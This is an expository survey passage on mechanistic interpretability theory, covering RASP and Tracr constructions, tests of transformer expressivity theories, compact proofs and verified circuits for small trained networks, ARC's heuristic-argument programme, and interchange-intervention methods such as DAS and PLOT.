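A construction proves that the architecture can implement an algorithm. Kozachinskiy and colleagues list three earlier constructions for parity besides their own, with different numbers of layers and ways to represent position. If someone trained a transformer to compute parity, the four constructions would be hypotheses about how it works, but it might use none of them. Weiss and colleagues compared trained transformers with RASP programs for the same tasks. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the attention patterns matched to varying degrees, and only partly for string reversal.

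An impossibility theorem can refute a mechanistic hypothesis without an experiment, such as the claim that some one-layer transformer computes parity at every length. But such theorems can't be used to decide between mechanisms that transformers can implement. The three-number adder might add x and y first or y and z first, and any transformer can easily do either.

Even a proof that training always succeeds would not show how a trained network performs the task, because networks can learn the same task in different ways. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small trained transformers and found two different programs for copying strings in which no pair of adjacent tokens occurs twice. One builds up statistics about triples of tokens in a feed-forward step, and the other uses only attention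 operations.

To settle the matter by proof, one would have to reason about the actual weights of one trained network, which is a separate line of work. (A theorem that any algorithm can be mapped onto any network, if the alignment map is free enough, doesn't help either.)

### Tracr, a compiler for known mechanisms

Constructions have another use, which is to make a network whose mechanism is known in advance. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer:

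1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
2. It works out which values each variable can take.
3. It turns each elementwise operation into a feed-forward block and each select-aggregate pair into an attention block.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

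One of the programs compiled with Tracr computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", which is the majority program without its last line. The compiled network has a residual stream 14 numbers wide. Twelve of them hold the input, one records whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the running fraction. One feed-forward layer and one attention head do all the computation, and the other two blocks do nothing. An interpretability method that reports a different mechanism for this network is wrong. Researchers have since used Tracr to check a method that finds circuits automatically.

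Compiled networks are easier to explain than trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists some of the differences: compiled networks use only hard attention, often have more layers than they need, and have a much wider residual stream than a trained network would use. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

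Lindner and colleagues' attempt to make their compiled networks more realistic shows how easily the known mechanism can be lost. They compressed the residual stream by training one matrix with gradient descent, keeping all other weights frozen and penalising any change in the layers' outputs. The network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without doing worse. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The original stored each token's destination as a choice among separate directions, while the compressed version seemed to store it as a single number, so the compiled program no longer described the network exactly.

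### Seven theories and 19 tasks

With so many theorems based on different assumptions, it is fair to ask which of them predict what real transformers do. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, turned seven theories into predictions that a task is easy or hard, and proved new results where a prediction was missing. Their 19 tasks include majority, parity, looking up an item by its position, binary addition, matching brackets and finding paths in graphs. They ran three kinds of test:

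- **Learning.** They trained transformers with 4 layers, 4 heads and a residual stream 256 numbers wide, on inputs of size 8 to 256 and on between 256 and 65,536 examples, with five random seeds each. A task counted as easy if any run succeeded at size 256.
- **Longer inputs.** They trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding, and one trained network had to succeed at every size.
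- **Pretrained language models.** They gave five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, three solved examples and then inputs of size up to 128, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The best model's result counted.

Success meant scoring at least 90% on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of the best constant answer and 100% is perfect accuracy. For parity, where the best constant answer is right half the time, a score of 90% requires 95% accuracy.

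The table gives the number of tasks on which each theory's prediction matched the result. Some tasks did not suit every test, so the totals differ. The last row gives the results for a rule under which every task is classed as hard, rather than for one of the theories.

| Theory | A task is easy if… | Learning (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Language models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | hard attention that only looks backwards can do it | 15 | 10 | 11 |
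| AC0 | fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can do it | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | the same circuits with threshold gates can do it | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | a program that only counts and compares can do it | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | many machines with little memory can do it in a fixed number of rounds of messages | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | wherever one cuts the input, the second part needs only a fixed amount of information from the first | 12 | 8 | 8 |
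| Sensitivity | average sensitivity grows more slowly than the input | 6 (of 9) | 5 (of 6) | 2 (of 7) |
| "Everything is hard" | never | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP does best among the theories that cover every task. But the baseline in the last row, which labels every task hard, beats TC0 and MPC on all three tests and beats every theory on language models. Much of a theory's score therefore depends on how often it predicts "hard". Star-free predicts "hard" for 11 of the 19 tasks and comes second on learning, even though it assumes hard attention. TC0 predicts "easy" for 17 tasks, and the small transformers learned 8 of those.

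The results are consistent with the theorem that soft-attention transformers can't do anything outside TC0. To compare the theories, Altabaa and colleagues treat membership in the class as a prediction of success, but they note that "easy" in such cases only means that the theory doesn't rule the task out.

Whether a task counts as "hard" in the experiments also depends on the training recipe. Matching one type of bracket at unlimited depth counted as easy because a single seed in one of the 27 combinations handled the longer inputs. The language models passed only two tasks, checking whether a list contains a given bit and whether it contains a given edge of a graph. But GPT-5 solved most of the task settings when Altabaa and colleagues switched reasoning on.

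### Correct predictions for the wrong reason

Star-free, AC0 and BAPO clearly fail on majority. They all predict that it is difficult, because they assume hard attention and can't aggregate over the whole input. But the small transformers learned it and generalized to inputs eight times longer than any in training, which is direct evidence that the assumption about attention is wrong.

Star-free, AC0, C-RASP and Sensitivity all predict that parity is hard, and the transformers did fail at it. But they failed even on strings of eight bits, which a theorem about what happens as string length grows without bound can't explain. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so the 65,536 training examples contain each one about 256 times. On a sample of those examples, the five networks got between 49.7% and 59.1% right, where guessing gets 50%. The four-layer construction for parity also suggests that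 depth was not the obstacle, although it uses a different positional encoding. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is training, and suspect that Sensitivity, the only learnability theory of the seven, comes closest to the real cause.

K-hop induction, a more intricate case, starts at the last symbol of a string and makes k hops. Each hop goes from the current symbol to its most recent earlier occurrence, then to the symbol just after that. In "b d c a b a", one hop from the final "a" leads to "b", and a second leads to "d". An induction head, the two-layer circuit described earlier that continues A B C A B with C, performs one hop. C-RASP is the only theory that predicts failure for every number of hops, because its attention is always a plain average and can't select a matching symbol.

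The small transformers learned one hop, and 5 of the 27 combinations handled longer inputs. They learned two hops only at size 8 and never learned three. The C-RASP prediction is therefore wrong for one hop and right for two and three. But it rests on the claim that attention can't look things up by content, which applies equally to one hop and is false there. Something else must have made two and three hops hard, and Altabaa and colleagues attribute the difficulty to learning.

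They also measure what C-RASP loses by leaving out this kind of lookup. Suppose a string lists L = 2^m keys, each with a one-bit value, and ends with a query for the value of one key. One soft-attention head can answer it with a residual stream m + 2 numbers wide. A C-RASP program has to finish most of its counting before it reaches the query, so its counts must distinguish all 2^L possible lists. If it uses s counts, each between 0 and L, they have at most (L + 1)^s combinations, so s must be at least L / log₂(L + 1). For m = 20, that is more than 52,000 counts, compared with a residual stream 22 numbers wide.

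Earlier theorems showed that C-RASP and soft-attention transformers with fixed precision can compute the same functions. But a C-RASP program may need tens of thousands of counters where a transformer needs a single lookup, so anyone who inferred the transformer's mechanism from this equivalence would look for counters it doesn't have.

In another task, the network reads a list of a graph's edges and then has to output whether a particular edge was in it. Star-free and C-RASP predict that this is hard, and the transformers did fail when only the final answer was labelled. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question first and labelled every edge as a match or not, the same architecture learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87%. The new format changed two things, so it isn't clear which helped more, but a transformer of this size can represent the lookup, so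 the original failure was again a failure of learning.

All of these results concern accuracy. Altabaa and colleagues did not look inside the networks that succeeded at majority, so the experiment does not show whether these networks average the bits, as the construction does.

### What theorems offer to experimenters

No experiment can cover every input of every length, so only a theorem can show that a kind of network will never do something, however long anyone trains it. RASP is also useful for studying trained networks. Weiss and colleagues found that their RASP programs helped predict how many layers and heads a transformer needs for a task.

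Theory may contribute most to mechanistic work by supplying hypotheses. If transformers cope with longer inputs because they have learned short RASP programs, we should be able to find those programs inside them. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier theory had not shown this, and set out to test it. They trained small transformers on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on lengths from 51 to 150. They then translated each network into a variant of RASP. The translation is exact if the rescaling steps behave linearly, but the resulting program can be enormous. For a network with four layers of four heads each that finds the most frequent character in a string, the program has 16,201,616 lines.

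They shortened each program by intervention, cutting parts whose removal hardly changed the output and replacing learned matrices with simple standard ones where they could. They accepted a shortened program if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. The 16-million-line program was reduced to three lines. It counts how often each character occurs and picks the largest count, which is essentially the majority algorithm that theorists had written down.

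| Tasks | Coped with longer inputs | Short program found | Did not cope | Short program found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This is good evidence for the theorists' idea, at least in small networks trained on one task each. The evidence is weaker for the formal languages, where the method found no short program in five networks that handled longer inputs. Huang and colleagues note that their method can miss an existing program, for instance when the rescaling steps are not close to linear. They doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, but think that one might contain such programs for particular tasks, as the induction heads in real language models suggest.

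## Proofs about a single trained network

A trained network is a completely specified mathematical object, so the claim that it carries out a certain algorithm is true or false in the same way as a claim about prime numbers. Mathematicians settle claims about primes by proof rather than by sampling. Geiger and colleagues, however, judged BERT on samples of 1,000 examples, and Huang and colleagues accepted a program that matched a network on 90% of inputs.

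The case for doing it this way has four steps:

1. Anyone can prove a claim about finitely many inputs by trying them all.
2. Language has far too many inputs for that.
3. A proof much shorter than trying everything has to exploit some structure in the network.
4. Trained weights contain a residue in which nobody has found any structure.

If all four are right, researchers can prove very little about a trained language model and have to rely on experiments.

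### Trying every input

For the three-number adder, a computer can easily check every input and every swap. Checking inputs alone would give no evidence about the mechanism, since it treats the network as a black box.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens. An interchange intervention uses two prompts, a base and a source, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸ possible pairs. A machine running 10¹⁸ prompts every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10³⁶ prompts by now.

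Sampling avoids the problem because its precision depends on the number of samples, not on the number of possible inputs. Ten thousand random prompts are enough to estimate a success rate to within about one percentage point. But if a network fails on one prompt in a billion, a sample of that size will almost certainly contain no failures.

A proof also needs a formal statement to prove, which the four steps leave out. "The model answers helpfully" isn't a formal statement. Mechanistic hypotheses are easier to state formally because a high-level model and an alignment map are exact, but nobody has formally defined a set of inputs such as "the sentences people write". The existing proofs therefore concern tasks where the right answer and the set of inputs are both easy to define.

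### Finding the largest of several numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how far an understanding of a network can shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer, to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs are few enough to try them all, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

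The networks all solve the task in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one less than it, almost regardless of their order, then copies what it attends to. On the input 5, 60, 62, 61, the head gives about 73% of its attention to 62, 21% to 61, 6% to 60 and almost none to 5.

Gross and colleagues turned this description into 102 proof strategies. Each strategy pairs a program, which reads a network's weights and computes a lower bound on its accuracy, with a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

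Their "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For a given largest number and last number, the worst case is one in which all the other numbers are the same. To show that the network is right on 10, 20, 50, 30, it is therefore enough to check simpler lists such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. Each list in the proof has at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows roughly with the cube of the vocabulary size, even for longer inputs.

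The shorter "sub-cubic" proofs also use the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of the number. The last column of the table gives the number of free parameters that would still be needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were right.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
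| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than enumeration, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The saving in operations grows with the length of the input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, enumeration would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof still took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

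The results also support the claim that short proofs depend on structure in the network. One step in the sub-cubic proof uses the fact that some of the network's components vary a lot with one number in the input and very little with another. Without this step, the proof takes about as much compute but guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9%. Proofs of the same type usually gave better guarantees for networks whose attention was closer to the idealised pattern.

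When Gross and colleagues pooled all the strategies, however, proofs that used more understanding of the network tended to give weaker guarantees. They attribute this to compression, because a shorter description of the network almost always leaves something out, and the proof has to cover the worst case for whatever is missing.

### Small errors with a large worst case

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices. Each matrix consists of a few simple patterns plus a remainder that looks like noise. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the combined remainder changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. Scores for neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the remainder has little effect.

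The difficulty is proving that cheaply. Multiplying out the matrices would settle it, but the shortest proofs save their time by not doing so. They have to put a limit on the remainder from the four matrices separately, and the limit depends heavily on the method:

| How the proof limits the remainder | Largest possible effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 |
| Best of the cheaper methods | 5.67 |
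| Multiply the largest stretch (singular value) of each matrix | about 43 |
| Add up the largest possible effects entry by entry, as the shortest proofs do | about 97 |
| Multiply the overall size (Frobenius norm) of each matrix | 2,732 |

The scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440. If the remainder could be as large as 2,732, it could make the network attend to any number and the proof would guarantee nothing, so Gross and colleagues rejected that method. The limit of 97 is also loose, but it still allows the 31.6% guarantee in the earlier table.

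The gap arises because errors mostly cancel in practice, while a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add in the same direction. The sum of 32 numbers that are each +1 or −1 at random is typically about 6 in size, but in the worst case it is 32. Each matrix multiplication adds up 32 products in this way, so the overestimate of the error compounds from one multiplication to the next. Gross and colleagues describe this as a "pessimal ablation" because the proof replaces whatever it leaves unexplained with the most damaging values possible.

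Gross and colleagues name these compounding errors as a key challenge for the approach, and suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why the errors stay small. This is a conjecture based on small networks, and nobody has proved that training must leave such unexplained errors. However, when they replaced the entries of the four remainders with random numbers from the same distribution, the largest effect averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders probably contain some structure that nobody has identified.

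They leave open whether such proofs can scale to larger models. They think the obstacle is mostly that the models are hard to understand.

### Two rival explanations and a third

If a good explanation makes a proof shorter, proofs can help us judge between explanations. Researchers have applied this idea to networks that learn to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and together they form the group S₅. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. There are only 14,400 pairs, and a network with one hidden layer can learn to get them all right.

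Two papers explained such networks differently. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed, with four lines of evidence, that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices using its nonlinear units, and converts the product back into a rearrangement. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, recreated the setup and concluded that each hidden unit is tied to a set of rearrangements (a coset), such as all those that move object 2 to place 4. On this account, the unit's two inputs cancel if the correct answer belongs to the set. Otherwise, the unit raises the scores of answers outside the set.

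Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the weights fit both descriptions but neither explained how the units work together. The matrix account left out how the nonlinear units multiply matrices. The coset account was consistent with many different sets of weights, some of which would perform badly.

Their own explanation adds a small set of vectors that the matrices permute. For S₅, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and rearranging the five objects rearranges the five vectors. Each ordered pair of vectors has at least one hidden unit, so the smallest complete circuit of this kind has 25 units. Together, these units give each candidate answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the correct answer.

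This symmetry is what makes a short proof possible:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Run it on one pair of rearrangements. By symmetry, its correct answer beats the alternatives by the same margin on all 14,400 pairs.
3. Calculate how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than that distance. The real network must be right on all of them.

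A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. It makes the distance in step 3 large, and few pairs or none pass step 4.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed 100% accuracy. Their proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. The coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% for every network, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either.

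When the researchers examined the failed proofs, they found that many of the networks departed from the explanation. Some, for example, lacked units for certain pairs of vectors. The 55 networks with neither of the two departures they had identified had an average guarantee of 91.7%. The researchers had thus found gaps in their understanding that they might not have noticed without the failed proofs.

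The new explanation also resolves the older puzzle of why the networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The circuit for the common type needs at least 25 units because its smallest set of vectors has five members, while the circuit for the rarer type needs at least 100 because its smallest set has ten.

A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless one is only weak evidence against it, so we shouldn't conclude that the coset explanation is false. Its claims about individual units are true, and the new explanation implies them. Turning an informal explanation into a proof also takes judgement, and Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been needlessly pessimistic when they did so for cosets.

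Wu and colleagues suggest that interventions can have the opposite weakness, because a wrong explanation can pass them. Stander and colleagues had used interventions to support the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which that explanation could not be right, and the results still favored it. Passing these interventions is therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, although failing them would have counted against it.

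*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's internal causes, however researchers arrived at it. However, these proofs concern accuracy. A causal abstraction also predicts what happens when someone changes an internal state, and the proof for S₅ does not test those predictions. The proof supports the explanation indirectly, because the explanation made it both short and tight.

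### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something closer to a mechanistic claim, namely that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the whole network. They use neural network verifiers, programs that can prove that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. The region can be continuous, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. Such a region contains infinitely many inputs, so they cannot be checked one by one.

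A verifier normally examines one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. For comparison, they also run the same procedure with a check on sampled inputs instead of a proof.

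| Image dataset | Sampled circuits that held over the whole region | Circuit size, sampled / proved | Time, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 180 s |

The proved circuits hold in every case by construction, and are only slightly larger than those checked on samples. On all four datasets, most of the circuits that had passed on samples failed somewhere in the region, which is a strong reason to doubt circuits that researchers have checked only that way. The proof method takes thousands of times longer to run than sampling.

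A circuit's score also depends on the values, such as zeros or averages, that the experimenter uses to ablate the rest of the network. Hadad and colleagues can instead prove that a circuit works for every combination of values that the other components take anywhere in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this standard, depending on the dataset.

Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can break when any single component is removed and still contain a smaller circuit that works. Suppose a network's output is the input bit x₂, and a proposed circuit has three components that compute x₂, x₁ and x₁. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so the two copies of x₁ cancel and the result is x₂. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a single component that still outputs x₂. They prove that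 this can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, and they give conditions under which their guarantees have that property.

These guarantees apply to small vision networks and small regions around chosen images. Verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Proving that a circuit reproduces the output also doesn't identify the algorithm the circuit carries out, so someone still has to work that out and test it.

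### Heuristic arguments

The compounding errors are a problem because a proof has to assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for an estimate of the typical case. In their example, treating the remainders as random gives an effect of about 1.3, which is closer to the true value of 1.85 than 5.67, the best of the worst-case bounds that take less compute.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, has centred its programme on this idea and describes the programme as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. A heuristic argument estimates a network's behaviour from its weights. It treats two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them, and the estimate is then revised. Such an argument can be wrong, unlike a proof, but it does not rely on sampling's assumption that untested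 inputs resemble tested ones.

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the difference with a network that takes n bits as input. Suppose a simple argument from the weights suggests that the average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A heuristic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it would update its estimate for those 100 inputs without treating them as evidence about the others. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects the weights to contain a short explanation, and the estimator should return 1 only after receiving that explanation.

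The approach has a large advantage for rare events, even though its caution seems perverse in that example. Suppose a disaster requires three things to go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million, and we can tell from the network's structure that they are independent. The disaster then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so we would need to sample around 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. About three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

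ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that this kind of reasoning can always do at least as well as sampling. For any network, there should be an explanation, not much longer than the list of weights, that lets an estimator match the accuracy of N random samples in about the time it takes to run them. The explanation need not make sense to humans, and ARC expects most of the structure in neural networks to be too complex for humans to understand. Success would therefore not necessarily produce a simple algorithm like those that causal abstractions describe. The conjecture is not fully formal, because ARC has not defined exactly which estimators count as "mechanistic".

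The best results so far are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. They track averages, correlations between pairs of activations and, for more precision, relations among three or four activations. On networks 256 units wide, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also prove, at least for polynomial activation functions, that the method beats sampling at any fixed depth once the network is wide enough.

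The advantage was clearest for rare events. Using the same amount of computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that many samples could detect, with a typical error below 30%.

The guarantees hold only before training, when the weights are random. This case is easier because there is no learned structure to miss, but it also means the network has no algorithm worth explaining. For trained networks, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues propose separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, but they leave this to future work.

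The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts that the structured part can always be recovered from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its code in a feasible amount of time beyond what its inputs and outputs already show. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, there might be a short explanation that nobody could find. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers admits that they do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this problem, and writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

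## Testing an abstraction by intervention

Researchers cannot yet apply proofs or heuristic arguments to trained language models, so they test mechanistic hypotheses about these models on samples of interventions. The tests differ in which activations an experimenter may change and in what the experimenter compares afterwards, so a hypothesis can get a perfect score on one test and fail another.

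### Counting agreements

To measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the experimenter draws many pairs of base and source inputs, makes the matching swap in the network and the algorithm for each pair, and counts how often the two outputs agree. Testing several variables together requires a separate source input for each variable.

The two-bit network with rotated axes, described earlier, has only 16 pairs of inputs, so we can work out an IIA by hand. The network should output yes only if both bits, p and q, are 1. Its hidden units are h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs yes if their sum is above 1.8. Suppose the hypothesis is that h1 carries p. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm takes p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, so it outputs yes. The network takes h1 = 0.60 from the source and h2 = 0.94 from the base, which sum to 1.54, so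 it outputs no.

That refutes the claim, but the network matches the algorithm on the other 15 pairs, so the IIA is 94%. Most of those matches are weak evidence, because the algorithm predicts "no" on 12 of the 16 pairs and a network that always answered "no" would score 75%. The swap should change the answer on only four pairs, and the network gets three of those right.

In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) guard against this by scoring pairs where the swap changes the high-level variable separately from pairs where it doesn't. They also point out that a high IIA supports a hypothesis only on the pairs tested and doesn't establish an exact abstraction. A score of 94% or even 99% is hard to interpret without knowing what a bad hypothesis would score on the same pairs.

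### Learning where a variable is

If the experimenter rotates the two hidden units back by 20 degrees and swaps the new coordinates, all 16 pairs agree. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such rotations in larger layers. It works like this:

1. Choose a layer and a number of directions, k.
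2. Start with k perpendicular directions of length 1, and store them as the columns of a matrix R.
3. For each base and source, replace the base's coordinates along those directions with the source's: h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base). Everything perpendicular to the k directions stays as it was.
4. Let the run finish, and measure how far the network's output is from the one the algorithm predicts.
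5. Adjust R by gradient descent to shrink that difference, leaving the network's weights alone, and repeat from step 3 with new pairs.
6. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The last step is necessary because DAS trains the alignment to pass the very test that then judges it.

The original experiment used a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is yes if the two pairs are both equal or both unequal. For example, the answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C). Geiger and colleagues trained small networks with three hidden layers until the networks solved the task perfectly on new objects. Their main hypothesis was that the networks first compute whether w = x and whether y = z, then compare the two results. They also tested an algorithm that computes only whether w = x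 as an intermediate step, and one that just stores the identity of w. All three algorithms always give the right answer.

The table shows the best IIA that DAS reached at each layer. Guessing gives about 0.50. The last column gives the best score at any layer from a search that tried blocks of neighbouring units one by one, without rotation.

| What the algorithm stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Search without rotation |
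|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Only w = x | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| The identity of w | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The main hypothesis fits perfectly at layer 1. The scores drop in later layers, presumably because those layers have already started to combine the two equalities into an answer.

A score can also be high because the directions that seem to carry "w = x" hold w and x separately. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by training a second rotation inside those directions to find the identity of w. It scored no better than 0.51, so the network seems to have computed the relation.

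The same check gave the opposite result on a language task. BERT had been trained to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the hypothesis was that it works out whether the first word entails the second. DAS found directions for this variable with an IIA of 1.00. But the second rotation found the identity of the first word inside those directions, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Despite the perfect IIA for the entailment variable, the directions apparently stored both words rather than the relation between them.

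Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on random, untrained networks that got the task right half the time. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because such a wide layer contains many random mechanisms to choose from. They took this as reassurance that DAS cannot create behaviour a network doesn't have, which seems fair for the small networks they had studied but less so for large ones. DAS also allows only rotations, and reruns of the experiment with non-linear maps have raised further doubts about what a high IIA means.

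The scores in the table come from the pairs that DAS trained on, and each is the best of three runs. Chang and colleagues later repeated the experiment ten times, with separate pairs for fitting, choosing the settings and final testing. DAS still averaged 99.7%, so overfitting does not explain the original result.

Their own method, PLOT, compares how swaps at different places change the output, and matches each high-level variable to the units whose effects are most similar. It averaged 99.3% using individual hidden units and no rotation, and took 4 seconds compared with 184 for DAS. This casts some doubt on the 0.60 in the table, because the search over blocks of neighbouring units may have missed a combination of individual units that captures the equalities. The comparison isn't exact, since PLOT can also weight units and scale up the swap, and the networks were different.

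With DAS, the experimenter has to search over both k and locations. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes the search over k by learning a mask, with values between 0 and 1, that determines how many directions each variable gets. The search over locations can still be slow. On a multiple-choice task in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers, Chang and colleagues took about eight and a half hours to run DAS everywhere and reached an average IIA of 90%. When they used PLOT to choose the layers first, the whole procedure took 25 minutes and reached 88%.

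### How Llama counts months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests the hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14, as in ordinary addition, and then converting 14 into February. Language models store the months in a circle, with December next to January, so moving six places around that circle would be another natural way to find the answer.

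The model's mistakes already suggest that it doesn't find the answer by moving around a circle, which should be equally easy whether or not the answer wraps into the next year. The model correctly answered every question about months where the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those where the answer wrapped into the next year.

They studied months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain sums such as "6+8=". For each task they drew 4,096 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly, trained DAS on 3,584 of them and tested it on the other 512. They looked for three variables at the last token: the starting item, the offset and the answer. In "six months after August", these are August, six and February. If they copy the starting item from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer December, two months after October.

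The results changed abruptly at the feed-forward part of layer 18:

| Task | Starting item, just before | Offset, just before | Answer, just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After this step, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had by then combined the month with the offset. These scores are probably slightly too high, because Feucht and colleagues also used the test pairs to choose the number of directions (up to 8 or 16 out of 4,096, depending on the task).

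None of this separates the two hypotheses, because both involve combining a month with an offset. The experiments that do separate them copied activations between tasks, within the directions that DAS had found. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February if the model computes 14 as an intermediate step. At layer 18, this produced the predicted answer about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention, and at least 40% of the time on all three calendar and clock tasks.

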